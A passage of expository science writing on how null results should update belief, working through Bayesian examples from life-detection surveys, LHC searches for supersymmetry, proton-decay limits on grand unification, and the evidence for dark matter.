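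### When the telescope misses life

All of this assumes that astronomers can tell for certain whether each planet has life. Angerhausen and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways. First, they allow for unsuitable planets in the sample, such as a small gas planet mistaken for a rocky one. These planets provide no information, so if they make up half the sample, the survey needs twice as many planets.

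The second problem is false negatives, planets with life that astronomers classify as lifeless. Angerhausen and colleagues represent a 20% uncertainty by counting a fifth of negative results as hidden positives, so fifty null results become forty lifeless planets and ten with life. The estimated share of planets with life then can't fall below 20%, however many planets the survey examines. Counted this way, an uncertainty of only 5% does more harm than a sample in which half the planets don't belong. The team concludes that a survey is worthwhile only if astronomers can classify each planet with great confidence.

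That is a worst case, as they say, and it assumes that life is common, since a fifth of the apparently lifeless planets would have it. A false-negative rate usually means the chance of missing life on a planet that has it. If that chance is 20%, a planet gives a null result with probability 1 − 0.8η, and surveying more planets continues to lower the limit. For fifty planets and a flat prior, the upper limit rises from 13% to 16%, and the credence that there is any life from 1.9% to 2.4%. Even a rate of 50% would leave the credence at 3.8%. Balbi and Grimaldi suggest that a rate near 50% may be realistic, since oxygen has been detectable in the Earth's atmosphere for only about half of the planet's history.

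The credence does have a floor if the misses share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life elsewhere never produces the gases that the telescopes look for. On the flat prior, the probability of fifty null results is then 0.1 + 0.9/51, or 0.118, and the credence falls only to 10.5%. Observing more planets would only bring it closer to 9.1%, the same floor as with the dead beacons. Angerhausen and colleagues advise asking a narrower question, such as how many planets of a certain size and temperature have both oxygen and methane above a set level. That makes each answer more reliable, but a null result would then count only against life that produces those two gases.

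## Supersymmetry after the Large Hadron Collider: two calculations

Astronomers have no theory of how common life should be, but physicists looking for supersymmetry had an argument about where its particles should be. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN has searched much of that range since 2010 without finding any. Two calculations of how far this should lower credence in supersymmetry differ widely. Balázs and colleagues find that the odds for one version of the theory should fall almost 200-fold. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, find that the odds for the theory in general should fall by a factor of 1.2 to 2.9, depending on who is judging.

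### A partner for every particle

Every known particle has a spin, a fixed quantity that behaves like rotation. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that each also has a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. The electron's partner would be the selectron, the quarks' partners would be squarks, and the partner of the gluon, which binds quarks together, would be the gluino. If the symmetry were exact, a selectron would weigh as much as an electron, and physicists would have found it long ago. So if supersymmetry is true, something must break the symmetry and make the partners heavier. The theory does not fix their masses, which could in principle lie anywhere up to the Planck scale.

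Physicists had several reasons to take supersymmetry seriously. The lightest partner could be stable and make up dark matter. The partners would also make the strengths of three of the fundamental forces come together at very high energies. Neither reason requires partners light enough for a collider to produce. The main reason to expect them at the LHC was naturalness.

### Naturalness as a parameter prior

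The Higgs boson's mass includes contributions from the quantum effects of the particles it interacts with. The review *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry – really?* (Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi 2025) explains that these contributions grow with the highest energy at which the theory holds. If it holds up to the Planck scale, they are vastly larger than the Higgs mass of 125 GeV and must cancel almost perfectly. Supersymmetry explains the cancellation, because a particle and its partner contribute with opposite signs. The remainder grows with the difference between their squared masses, so the explanation works well only if the partners weigh no more than about 1 TeV (1,000 GeV). Physicists call a theory natural if it needs no unexplained cancellation.

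Dawid and Wells give a simplified version of the same problem. In a supersymmetric theory, the squares of two partner masses must differ by the square of the Z boson's mass, which is 91 GeV. If both partner masses are around 100 GeV, this requires no coincidence. If both are around 3,000 GeV, their squares are near 9 million and must differ by only about 8,300, a coincidence of one part in a thousand.

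A physicist can express this argument as a prior on the mass m. The chance of a sufficiently close cancellation falls roughly as 1/m², so the physicist might start from a log-uniform prior and weight each mass by 1/m². If the prior starts at 100 GeV, the share above a mass M is then (100/M)². A search that rules out everything below 1,000 GeV leaves 1% of the prior and lowers a credence of 50% to 1%. A physicist who sees nothing suspicious in the cancellation might keep the log-uniform prior from 100 GeV to the Planck scale, and the same search would then lower the credence only to 48%.

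Dawid and Wells describe two groups of physicists. The larger group thinks that a finely tuned theory is less likely to be true, though its members disagree about how much tuning is too much. The smaller group dismisses fine-tuning because nobody can analyse it rigorously, so for them the LHC's failure to find supersymmetric partners should not reduce belief in supersymmetry at all.

Strumia (1999), in *Naturalness of supersymmetric models*, made the calculation for a real model a decade before the LHC began. He drew the ratios between the model's mass parameters at random, all of order one, and set the overall scale so that the Z boson had its measured mass. In about 95% of the draws, accelerators would already have found at least one of the resulting partner particles, mostly at LEP2, the higher-energy phase of LEP. The most typical mass for the chargino, a charged partner particle, was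 about 30 GeV, far below the limit. Drawing some of the parameters uniformly on a logarithmic scale instead gave the same 95%.

In the terms of the desk example, the detection chance s was 0.95. Strumia put the remaining 5%, the chance of a miss, into Bayes' rule. A credence of 50% falls to 4.8% and one of 90% falls to 31%, while someone who was certain remains certain and concludes that we live in an unusual part of the parameter space. So a physicist who held the natural prior should have lost most of their confidence in this model before the LHC started colliding protons. Strumia also pointed out that once someone accepts one numerical accident, a slightly larger one is no longer so improbable, and it could put squarks and gluinos beyond the LHC's reach.

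### What the collider has excluded

Two large detectors at the LHC, ATLAS and CMS, record the collisions. In most versions of supersymmetry, partners are produced in pairs and decay into ordinary particles and the lightest partner, which escapes undetected. Experimenters therefore look for collisions in which momentum seems to be missing. The protons collide at 13 to 13.6 TeV, but each quark or gluon inside them carries only part of that energy, so the search is limited to much lower masses.

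Constantin and colleagues report that the highest mass limits, at 95% confidence, are about 2.4 TeV for gluinos and the squarks of the lighter quarks, 1.3 TeV for stops, the partners of the top quark, and 1 TeV for the partners of the particles that carry the electroweak force. Newer searches have changed these figures little. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (2025) excludes gluinos below 2.25 TeV in decays that produce tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron. Its *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026) excludes stops up to 1.06 TeV in one type of decay, which improves on earlier ATLAS results of the same kind by about 10%.

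These limits assume that the collider produces only two or three new particles, which usually decay in a single way, and the limits shift under other assumptions. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2026) reports that ATLAS excludes stops up to 1.23 TeV if they always decay into top quarks and a massless invisible particle. If half of them decay into charm quarks instead, a dedicated search excludes them only up to 0.8 TeV.

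A full supersymmetric theory has many partners and many possible decays, which spread the signal over several searches. Physicists often study a version with 19 free parameters. Constantin and colleagues note that some gluinos as light as 1 TeV and stops as light as 0.4 TeV survive the ATLAS searches in that version. So the sensitivity at a given mass is well below 100% even inside the published limits.

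### First calculation: the constrained model

Balázs and colleagues chose a much simpler version, the constrained minimal supersymmetric standard model. It assumes that, at a very high energy, all the spin-0 partners share one mass parameter, M0, and the spin-1/2 partners of the force carriers share another, M1/2. The only other parameters are two numbers and a sign. From all of these, a computer program can calculate the mass of every partner and of the Higgs boson. The team let M0 and M1/2 vary from 10 GeV to 2 TeV. They compared this model with the Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces, plus a dark-matter particle that the new data would not constrain.

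They used two parameter priors. The first was log-uniform in both mass parameters. The second, the natural prior, came from updating flat priors on the underlying parameters with the measured mass of the Z boson. Versions that give the right mass only through a close cancellation occupy little of the parameter space, so this prior gives them little probability.

#### Partial Bayes factors

The team started from a baseline of older data, including the amount of dark matter, LEP's direct searches for partners, and the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. They left readers to decide what odds those data justify. Then they added three batches of newer results and calculated a Bayes factor for each. Statisticians call these partial Bayes factors because each covers only part of the evidence and takes the earlier data as given.

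To get each partial Bayes factor, the team averaged the probability of the data over the parameter space, with and without the new batch, and divided the first average by the second. They did the same for the Standard Model and took the ratio of the two results. The averages required about 100 million evaluations of the model. Simulating how the ATLAS search would respond to a single version took an hour, so the team trained a neural network on simulated versions to predict which ones the search would exclude. They tuned it to be cautious about excluding versions, and it missed about a tenth of those it should have excluded.

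| Data added | Log prior | Natural prior | Credence, starting from 50% (log prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEP Higgs limit and XENON100 dark-matter search | 1:14.7 | 1:18.6 | 6.4% |
| ATLAS direct search for partners, 2011 data | 1:2.04 | 1:1.97 | 3.2% |
| ATLAS signs of a Higgs boson, February 2012 | 1:6.1 | 1:5.4 | 0.5% |
| All three | 1:185 | 1:197 | 0.5% |

A factor of 1:14.7 means that the odds for the constrained model are divided by 14.7. The Higgs results account for almost all of the reduction in the odds. The direct search, the only null result from the LHC in the table, reduced them least, by a factor of about two. Harold Jeffreys's scale for describing Bayes factors in words classes a factor of that size as "barely worth mentioning".

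The Higgs mattered so much because its mass is not a free parameter in the constrained model. Light partners generally imply a light Higgs boson, and LEP had excluded a Higgs lighter than 114.4 GeV. That limit left the constrained model with 1/52 of its prior probability. The Standard Model also lost probability, because its Higgs mass was uncertain, but it kept 1/3.5. The factor of 14.7 is the ratio of these two reductions. The 2012 results, which pointed to a mass near 125 GeV, fitted only a small part of the constrained model's remaining probability. The Standard Model's best fit to them was also better, by a factor of 1.8.

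The size of each factor depends on the order of the data, as with the two searches for a particle of unknown mass. By the time the team added the direct search, the LEP Higgs limit had already ruled out many of the light versions that the search could have found. The search would have had a larger effect if the team had added it first. XENON100 likewise had a negligible effect because earlier results had already ruled out nearly everything it excluded. Balázs and colleagues acknowledge that an independent exclusion of the same region should give some reassurance that neither experiment made a mistake, but their calculation leaves this out because it treats every experiment as fully reliable.

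#### The muon's magnetism

The total depends heavily on one item in the baseline, the measured magnetism of the muon. The measurement differed from the Standard Model's prediction, and light partners could account for the difference, so including it concentrated the constrained model's prior on light partners, which the later data disfavored most. Physicists disputed the prediction, so the team repeated the calculation without the muon measurement. The total changed from 1:185 to 1:8.3 on the log prior and from 1:197 to 1:26 on the natural prior. Starting from even odds, credence in the constrained model would then be 11% on the log prior or 4% on the natural prior, instead of 0.5%.

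These figures are rough because the team reweighted its old samples instead of drawing new ones, and few of those samples were at the high masses that now mattered more. With the log prior, the direct search appeared to favour the constrained model slightly. A search that only rules out versions of a model cannot favour it, and the team attributes the result to the reweighting. They expect the figures without the muon to overstate the damage.

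A reader who uses the larger totals should also raise the constrained model's starting odds for explaining the muon, which the Standard Model could not do at all. The totals include the drawback of having to explain the muon, a prior concentrated at low masses, but not this benefit. The starting odds should also include credit for explaining why the Higgs boson is so light. Balázs and colleagues give the example of somebody who starts at 50 to 1 in favour of the constrained model. A total of 1:200 leaves that person at 1 to 4, or a credence of 20%.

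#### The 2 TeV ceiling

Balázs and colleagues capped the mass parameters at 2 TeV because scanning higher values would have taken too much computing time. They say that the cap exaggerates the evidence against the constrained model as a whole, and that priors favouring higher masses would weaken their result.

The size of the effect depends on how much probability the baseline data left above the ceiling. If that share was 5%, and those heavier versions predicted all the new data as well as the Standard Model did, the Bayes factor would be 0.95/185 + 0.05, or about 1:18. If the share was 20%, it would be about 1:5. In both cases, most of the Bayes factor comes from the versions above the ceiling.

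*Bayesian implications of current LHC supersymmetry and dark matter detection searches* (Roszkowski, Sessolo and Tsai, 2012) extends the range of M0 to 4 TeV because the group's earlier fit had found a sizeable region of surviving probability at high M0. Direct searches at the LHC generally can't reach that region, but telescopes and underground detectors looking for dark matter can test it. The fit does not compare the constrained model with a rival, so it cannot be used to correct the 1:185 figure.

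The comparison also depends on the choice of rival. The Standard Model had only one unknown that the new data could test, the Higgs mass. A rival with as many adjustable parameters as the constrained model would probably have lost more of its prior probability, and the constrained model would have looked better.

### Second calculation: supersymmetry in general

Dawid, a philosopher of physics, and Wells, a physicist, consider low-energy supersymmetry of any kind, including versions in which some partners are as heavy as about 1,000 TeV. Balázs and colleagues leave the starting odds to the reader, but Dawid and Wells try to work out what odds a reasonable physicist should have had.

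Their hypotheses combine two yes-or-no questions. One is whether low-energy supersymmetry exists. The other is whether there is a grand unified theory, in which the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces merge into one at very high energy. The evidence comes from both the collider and older physics:

- the known matter particles fit the patterns that grand unified theories require
- the strengths of the three forces converge at high energy
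- the scale of the weak force is 16 orders of magnitude below the Planck scale
- nobody has seen a proton decay
- the Higgs boson is lighter than 150 GeV
- neither LEP2 nor the LHC has found any partners.

#### Four physicists

The model has four imaginary physicists. Agent A is optimistic about how well scientists can judge untested theories, C is pessimistic, and B is in between. Agent B* agrees with B except that B* doubts naturalness. Before considering the six pieces of evidence, A, B and B* have a credence of 10% in low-energy supersymmetry, and C has 5%. Their credences in grand unification are half as large.

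The agents also set aside some credence for explanations that nobody has thought of. For the convergence of the three forces, for example, A gives 1.25% to an unknown explanation, B gives 2.5% and C gives 5%. This limits how strongly a coincidence can count as evidence. Dawid and Wells put the chance of an accidental convergence at one in a thousand, but an unknown explanation would make the convergence certain, so C must give it a probability of at least about 5%. For the same reason, it hardly matters whether a cancellation is accurate to one part in 10^4 or one part in 10^16.

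Most of the support for supersymmetry comes through grand unification. The strengths of the forces converge much more accurately if partners exist, so evidence for unification also raises credence in the partners. Before the LEP2 and LHC results, the credence in low-energy supersymmetry is 82% for A, 69% for B, 63% for B* and 22% for C.

#### Split supersymmetry and the factor of one half

In the simplest versions of supersymmetry, all the partner particles have similar masses. In split supersymmetry, the partners of the matter particles are far heavier than those of the force carriers. The forces still converge and there is still a dark-matter candidate, but the theory no longer explains why the Higgs boson is light. Dawid and Wells give half of the prior for supersymmetry to the split version, which the LHC could not rule out, and half to the versions that it should have found. So s is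 0.5, the null result has a likelihood of 0.5 under supersymmetry, and the odds halve. The pessimist's credence falls from 22% (odds of 0.28 to 1) to 12% (0.14 to 1).

The null result also removes an argument for supersymmetry. The large gap between the weak scale and the Planck scale had supported the theory because the partner particles would stabilise it. Split supersymmetry does not stabilise the gap, so once it is the only version left, the gap no longer favours supersymmetry over its rivals. Dawid and Wells therefore drop this evidence after the LHC. Equivalently, the gap had made the natural versions more probable than the split ones, so the LHC ruled out more than half of supersymmetry's probability. For the optimist, who trusted the argument most, it ruled out about 80%.

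The Higgs mass, by contrast, raises the probability of supersymmetry. Supersymmetry requires a Higgs boson lighter than about 150 GeV, and Dawid and Wells give that outcome a probability of 0.9 under supersymmetry. The Standard Model allows masses up to about 700 GeV, and they give a light Higgs a probability of 0.3 under that model, or 0.6 if there is also grand unification. Each agent adds a 10% chance that some other theory requires a light Higgs.

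The first and last columns of figures in the table are Dawid and Wells's. The two between them follow from their likelihoods.

| Agent | Before LEP2 and the LHC | After halving the odds | After also dropping the naturalness argument | After also counting the Higgs mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, optimist | 82% | 69% | 48% | 61% |
| B, in between | 69% | 53% | 40% | 54% |
| B*, doubts naturalness | 63% | 46% | 40% | 54% |
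| C, pessimist | 22% | 12% | 10% | 19% |

If the Higgs mass were left out, the LHC results would have lowered every agent's credence by a large fraction. When it is included, the pessimist's credence falls by only three percentage points. The optimist's falls the most, because the optimist had relied most on naturalness. B and B* disagreed about naturalness before the LHC and agree afterwards, since the naturalness argument no longer affects either of them.

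#### Two judgements behind the result

The first is the half share given to split supersymmetry. The null result in Dawid and Wells's model includes LEP2, but the papers they cite for split supersymmetry date from 2003 to 2005, after LEP2 had failed to find partners. As with the Oort-cloud version of Planet Nine, a version of the hypothesis must get the weight it deserved before the searches, and physicists in the 1990s would probably have given split supersymmetry much less than half. If its share had been 10%, the final odds would be five times lower, and the credences would be 24% for A, 19% for B and B*, and 4% for C. The right share is hard to fix because a version that nobody has yet described can still deserve some credence, but the choice of share changes the result more than any measurement on the list.

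The figure of one half also simplifies what the detectors can do. It assumes that every ordinary version is excluded, but many survive in the 19-parameter model, and counting them would make the drop smaller. It also assumes that every split version is out of reach, but Sekmen (2025), in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2*, reports that CMS has excluded split-supersymmetry gluinos up to 1.8 TeV for some lifetimes. Counting those exclusions would make the drop larger.

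The second judgement concerns when the agents learned that the Higgs boson was light. Precision measurements of other particles had suggested this before the LHC found the Higgs. Balázs and colleagues combined those measurements into a prior for the Higgs mass in the Standard Model, centred on 90 GeV. About 93% of that prior lies below 150 GeV, so a light Higgs was hardly a surprise under either theory by the time of its discovery.

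The precision measurements are still evidence for supersymmetry on Dawid and Wells's assumptions, but most of that evidence arrived before the LHC did. Counting it as pre-LHC evidence leaves the final credences unchanged and raises the starting ones to about 88% for A, 80% for B, 76% for B* and 38% for C. The pessimist's credence then falls from 38% to 19%, instead of from 22% to 19%. The drop in the original version is small in good part because the Higgs mass is counted in the same period as the null result.

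### Why the answers differ

| | Balázs and colleagues | Dawid and Wells |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Constrained supersymmetry | Any low-energy supersymmetry |
| Highest masses allowed | 2 TeV for M0 and M1/2 | About 1,000 TeV |
| Rival | Standard Model with dark matter | Standard Model, with or without grand unification or unknown explanations |
| Direct searches for partners | Divide the odds by about 2 | Divide the odds by 2 |
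| Higgs mass | Divides the odds by about 90 to 100 | Multiplies the odds by about 1.7 to 2.2 |
| Overall change in the odds | Divided by 185 to 197 | Divided by 1.2 to 2.9 |

The direct searches have about the same effect in both calculations, though for unrelated reasons. Balázs and colleagues calculated how much of the surviving parameter space a 2011 search had excluded, while Dawid and Wells judged that the whole record of null results ruled out half of the possibilities. The totals differ mostly because of the Higgs boson, which counts heavily against supersymmetry in the first calculation and in its favour in the second.

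The choice of hypothesis is part of the explanation. With mass parameters below 2 TeV, the constrained model has trouble producing a Higgs boson as heavy as 125 GeV. According to Constantin and colleagues, that mass requires either an average stop mass above about 3 TeV or a particular kind of mixing between the stops. A theory that allows partners of 1,000 TeV can produce a Higgs boson of that mass without difficulty.

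The two teams also describe the Higgs mass measurement differently. Balázs and colleagues treat it as a value close to 125 GeV, which few versions of the constrained model predict, while Dawid and Wells treat it as "below 150 GeV", which nearly every version of supersymmetry predicts. The vaguer description leaves out information. A supersymmetric theory whose prior favoured superpartner masses near 1 TeV would tend to predict a Higgs lighter than 125 GeV, so it would lose probability if the calculation used the exact value.

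The two calculations also compare supersymmetry with different versions of the Standard Model. Balázs and colleagues compare the constrained model with a version in which the Higgs is already expected to be light, while the other calculation uses a version in which the Higgs could have had almost any mass up to 700 GeV. The measured Higgs mass favours supersymmetry only over the second version.

The Higgs mass also affects how surprising the null result is. Someone who first learns that the Higgs weighs 125 GeV may conclude that the stops probably weigh more than 3 TeV. The LHC can exclude stops only up to about 1.3 TeV, so this person will not expect it to find them, and the null result for stops will have a Bayes factor close to 1. Someone who learns of the null result first will find it more surprising, and will then find the Higgs mass less surprising.

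### Fits to the later data

Neither calculation uses all the collisions the LHC recorded between 2015 and 2018. CMS did use them in a Bayesian fit of the 19-parameter version, which Sekmen describes. The team built a prior from measurements of the Higgs mass and rare decays, and from LEP's limits. It drew about 500,000 sample versions from that prior and simulated how seven kinds of CMS search would respond to each one.

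For any range of masses, the fit gives a survival probability, the share of versions that the searches do not rule out. This is 1 − s, calculated separately for each region. The searches shift the probable masses of the partners upwards, but leave a separate group of versions in which the chargino weighs less than 1 TeV and is only about 1 GeV heavier than the lightest partner. The chargino's decay then releases so little energy that it is hard to detect.

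The fit assumes that supersymmetry is true, so it shows where the partners could still be, not how likely they are to exist. Its prior already includes the measured Higgs mass, so it doesn't show the effect that dominates the other two calculations. It also covers only some of the CMS searches, and Sekmen expects that adding others may change the results.

Constantin and colleagues made a similar check for the partners of the electroweak force carriers and the Higgs bosons. They applied up to 33 ATLAS and CMS searches, in combination, to a published sample of versions of supersymmetry. The searches definitely excluded only a small region, and many versions with light charginos remained allowed.

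How much this matters depends on which partners a physicist expects to be light. Constantin and colleagues describe a newer definition of naturalness that counts only the terms that directly set the mass of the Z boson. Under this definition, gluinos and stops can weigh several TeV without much fine-tuning, but the higgsinos, the partners of the Higgs bosons, must weigh less than about 200 to 400 GeV. The LHC often fails to detect higgsinos, so someone who adopts the newer definition has a much lower s than someone who expected light stops, and loses less credence from the same null result.

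A physicist who believed in light stops before the LHC, and adopted the new definition because the collider found none, should still first lower their belief in supersymmetry by as much as the old prior implies. The new definition does make a testable prediction, since the High-Luminosity LHC, the planned upgrade of the collider, should be able to search much, but not all, of the higgsino range.

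## Proton decay and dark matter: when one version fails and the general idea survives

Much of the disagreement over supersymmetry arose because one calculation tested a single narrow version and the other tested the whole family. Most general ideas in physics come in several versions, and a search usually reaches only some of them. A null result then lowers credence in the tested versions most, lowers credence in the general idea less, and raises credence in the untested versions.

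### Updating over versions

Suppose a physicist has 60% credence in a general hypothesis with three versions: A at 30%, B at 20% and C at 10%. The other 40% is the probability that none of them is true. A search has a 90% chance of finding A if A is true, but can't detect B or C. When it finds nothing, A keeps a tenth of its 30 points, and everything else keeps all of its points. That leaves 73 points, and dividing by 73 turns them back into probabilities. An equally sensitive search for B later finds nothing either.

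| | Before | After the search for A | After the search for B | If A and B were certainly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 30% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Version B | 20% | 27% | 4% | 0% |
| Version C | 10% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| The general hypothesis | 60% | 45% | 27% | 20% |
| None of them | 40% | 55% | 73% | 80% |

The detection chance s for the general hypothesis is the average of its versions' detection chances, weighted by their shares of the credence. Version A had half of the 60%, so s for the first search is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The null result lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.825, and the credence from 60% to 45%.

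When A fails, Bayes' rule divides its probability among all the remaining possibilities in proportion to their own probabilities, and the most probable of these is "none of them". Giving everything A lost to B and C would be a mistake, because the general hypothesis would then stay at 60% as long as any version survived. B was half as probable as "none of them" before the first search and still is afterwards. Over the course of the table, C's probability doubles while that of the general hypothesis falls by two-thirds.

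The result is very different if the physicist starts at 99% for the general hypothesis, split among the versions in the same proportions. The first search lowers that only to 98%, and even the certain failure of both A and B lowers it only to 94%. So physicists who still believe an idea after its favourite version fails may have a good reason (strong evidence for the general idea that doesn't depend on any version) or a bad one (the habit of raising the probabilities of B and C to make up for the loss of A).

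Dividing a theory's prior among its versions is like spreading it over the values of a parameter, but in fewer, larger pieces. Dawid and Wells describe a theory with an adjustable parameter as a set of "sub-theories", one for each value, which get equal credence if nothing else is known. They warn that this equal split is only a starting point unless some physical reason favours that way of dividing the range.

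### A lifetime of 10^30 years

The simplest grand unified theory, SU(5), has 24 force-carrying particles. Physicists already knew of twelve: eight gluons, the photon, and the three carriers of the weak force. The other twelve, the X and Y bosons, would be far too heavy for any collider to make. But they would allow quarks to turn into lighter particles such as positrons, so protons, which otherwise seem to last forever, would occasionally decay.

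The proton's lifetime grows as the fourth power of the mass of the X and Y bosons, which is close to the unification scale, the energy at which the forces merge. Around 1981, when Paul Langacker published a long review of the subject, physicists generally expected a lifetime of about 10^30 years. Experimenters can look for decays this rare by watching many protons at once, since a ton of water contains about 3 × 10^29 of them.

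The Irvine-Michigan-Brookhaven experiment, IMB, did this in a tank of water in an Ohio salt mine. Its first result covered 80 days and about 3,300 tons of water. If the proton lifetime were 10^30 years, about 240 protons in the water should have decayed in that time. The team found no decay of the expected type, and in the summer of 1983 it announced that the lifetime was at least 1.9 × 10^31 years, at 90% confidence.

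The evidence from a search like this weakens gradually as the proposed lifetime gets longer, with no sharp cutoff at the limit. If the lifetime were exactly at the limit, the team should have detected 2.3 decays on average, but because decays are random, it would have seen none 10% of the time. At a lifetime of 10^30 years, it should have detected 44 on average, and the probability of seeing none would have been about 10^-19. At ten times the limit, the average would have been only 0.23, and the team would have seen none 79% of the time. The result all but ruled out the expected lifetime but had little bearing on lifetimes 100 times longer.

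Dawid and Wells describe the announcement as a surprise and an extreme disappointment. Excitement about unification waned, and confidence stayed low for the rest of the 1980s.

### A prior that was too narrow

Dawid and Wells think the physicists had been far too sure of their prediction. They could easily have been, because the predicted proton lifetime depends on the fourth power of the unification scale. Estimates put that scale between 10^13 and 10^14 GeV, and this tenfold range in the scale becomes a 10,000-fold range in the lifetime. To know the lifetime to within a factor of ten either way, a theorist would have had to know the scale to within a factor of 1.8 either way. The constant that multiplies the fourth power is also hard to calculate.

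The table shows how the width of the prior affects a 50% credence in unification. Each row uses a log-uniform prior on the lifetime and, for simplicity, treats the limits as sharp cutoffs. The last column uses the limit from Super-Kamiokande, a much larger water tank in Japan. By 2020 it had found no decay into a positron and a neutral pion, which put the lifetime for that decay above 2.4 × 10^34 years.

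| Prior on the lifetime (years) | Credence after IMB | Credence after Super-Kamiokande |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 to 10^32 | 15% | 0% |
| 10^28 to 10^36 | 37% | 17% |
| 10^28 to 10^40 | 42% | 32% |

Someone with the prior in the first row was right to lose most of their confidence in 1983, but their prior was mistaken. A longer lifetime did not require exotic theory either. In 1993 Lavoura and Wolfenstein pointed out that SO(10), a larger unified theory that needs no supersymmetry, easily allows lifetimes well above the IMB limit. Dawid and Wells add that it also allows lifetimes above present limits.

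### What the 1991 measurements changed

By 1991, measurements at the LEP collider were precise enough to extrapolate the strengths of the forces to very high energies. That year, Amaldi and others found that the three strengths meet almost exactly, at about 2 × 10^16 GeV, if supersymmetric partners exist. This energy is 200 times the upper end of the earlier range. All else being equal, that makes the proton's predicted lifetime 200^4, or 1.6 billion, times longer, so 10^30 years becomes about 10^39. Supersymmetry also adds other ways for the proton to decay, some of them faster, so the predictions of supersymmetric unified theories cover a very wide range.

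Confidence in unification then recovered because the calculated strengths of the three forces met at high energy, which would be a strange coincidence if the forces were unrelated. The longer predicted proton lifetime can't explain the recovery. It made the theory compatible with the null result, but rival theories had predicted that result all along, so compatibility could at best reduce the loss of confidence.

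The likelihoods that Dawid and Wells assign can separate the two effects. The probability of failing to see proton decay is 0.1 for unified theories without supersymmetry, 0.5 for those with it, and close to 1 if there is no unification. The probability that the strengths of the forces meet is 0.2, close to 1, and 0.001 in the same three cases. A physicist might begin with even odds on unification, mostly in its non-supersymmetric form, and also allow a 2.5% chance that some unknown mechanism makes the strengths meet.

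| | At the start | After no proton decay | After the strengths meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unification without supersymmetry | 40% | 7% | 12% |
| Unification with supersymmetry | 10% | 8% | 70% |
| No unification | 50% | 85% | 18% |

The supersymmetric version overtakes the other after the null result, even though its own credence drops slightly, because it loses half its points while the other loses nine-tenths. This small lead becomes important when the second piece of evidence arrives, because that evidence also favours the supersymmetric version, by nearly five to one.

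The table may underestimate the probability of the version without supersymmetry. In that version the force strengths fall well short of meeting at a single value, so it needs large corrections from heavy particles at the unification scale. As Dawid and Wells point out, corrections that large can also raise the unification scale to 10^16 GeV, which gives the proton a long enough lifetime to be consistent with the null results. The two objections therefore overlap, and multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 counts part of the difficulty twice. If every such theory that escapes the proton limit also fits the measured strengths, the joint probability is 0.1 instead of 0.02. The final credences become 39% for unification without supersymmetry, 49% for unification with it and 13% for no unification.

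Later, much stricter limits on proton decay have not caused another crisis. Supersymmetric theories allow proton lifetimes too long for even the next generation of detectors to test, so each new limit rules out only a small part of the prior. According to Dawid and Wells, the failure to find partner particles has done more to weaken belief in supersymmetric unification. Keeping that belief despite the proton limits is reasonable for anyone who really held so wide a prior in advance, but it also means that the only proton-detector result that could change their minds much is a discovery.

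### Two questions about dark matter

Unification had one main line of support in 1983 and lost much of its standing when its best-known prediction failed. Dark matter, by contrast, has kept its standing through decades of failed searches for its particles. Astronomers use the term for whatever supplies the extra gravity they observe in galaxies and beyond, and it would account for about 80% of all matter. Backreaction's *Dark Matter* (2021), a physics blogger's account of how one person's opinion changed over two decades, treats whether it consists of particles as a separate question. The evidence for dark matter comes from astronomy and doesn't depend on which particle it is.

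The forum post *Dark Matters* ranks the main lines of evidence by how hard they are for rival theories to explain. Stars and gas at the edges of galaxies orbit too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold them. The post counts this as one of the weaker arguments, because it suggested dark matter in the first place and every rival theory starts by trying to reproduce it. Clusters of galaxies bend light from objects behind them as if they had about six times their visible mass. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters passed through each other and their hot gas collided and slowed down, but the bending of light shows that most of the mass carried on with the galaxies.

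The post's strongest evidence for dark matter is the cosmic microwave background. In the early universe, light exerted pressure on ordinary matter but not on dark matter, so the two affected the ripples in this background differently. More ordinary matter raises the odd-numbered peaks in the spectrum relative to the even-numbered ones, while the amount of dark matter shows mainly in the height of the third peak. The measured pattern fits a universe in which ordinary matter supplies about 5% of the energy and dark matter about 26%. Astronomers proposed dark matter long before detailed measurements of the pattern began around 2000, so those measurements could have contradicted the proposal.

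Allzén (2026), in *Evidential Reconfiguration as Bayesian Confirmation For Dark Matter*, studies how the earliest evidence came to support dark matter. By the early 1970s, astronomers knew that galaxies in clusters move too fast and that the outer parts of spiral galaxies rotate too fast, but they mostly treated these as separate local puzzles. In 1974 two groups, one including Jeremiah Ostriker and the other Jaan Einasto, proposed that every galaxy sits inside a massive halo. Neither group had new observations, but Allzén argues that the proposal still provided new support for dark matter because it made each puzzle informative about the other.

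Suppose the missing mass in galaxies and the missing mass in clusters could each have any of ten sizes, all equally likely. The sizes would agree one time in ten if the two puzzles had unrelated causes, and every time if the same halos caused both. Finding agreement therefore multiplies the odds for halos by ten, even if astronomers had known both sizes for years.

Part of the original motivation for halos has since failed, but the idea of halos has survived. Ostriker's group noted that halos might supply enough mass to make the universe "just closed", which some cosmologists favoured for reasons that had little to do with observation. The universe does appear to have the flat geometry that goes with that density, but matter of all kinds supplies only about 31% of the density needed, and dark energy supplies the rest.

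### The favourite candidate

For decades the favourite dark matter candidate was the weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP. The physicist Sean Carroll explains why in a 2023 episode of his podcast, whose transcript is on Preposterous Universe. If dark matter particles once collided often with ordinary ones in the hot early universe, the collisions would have stopped as the universe expanded, leaving some particles over. The number left depends mainly on how strongly they interact, and an interaction roughly as strong as the weak force would leave the observed amount. Physicists already had other reasons to expect new particles at that scale, including supersymmetric partners. Carroll cautions that the match is loose, with room for a couple of factors of ten.

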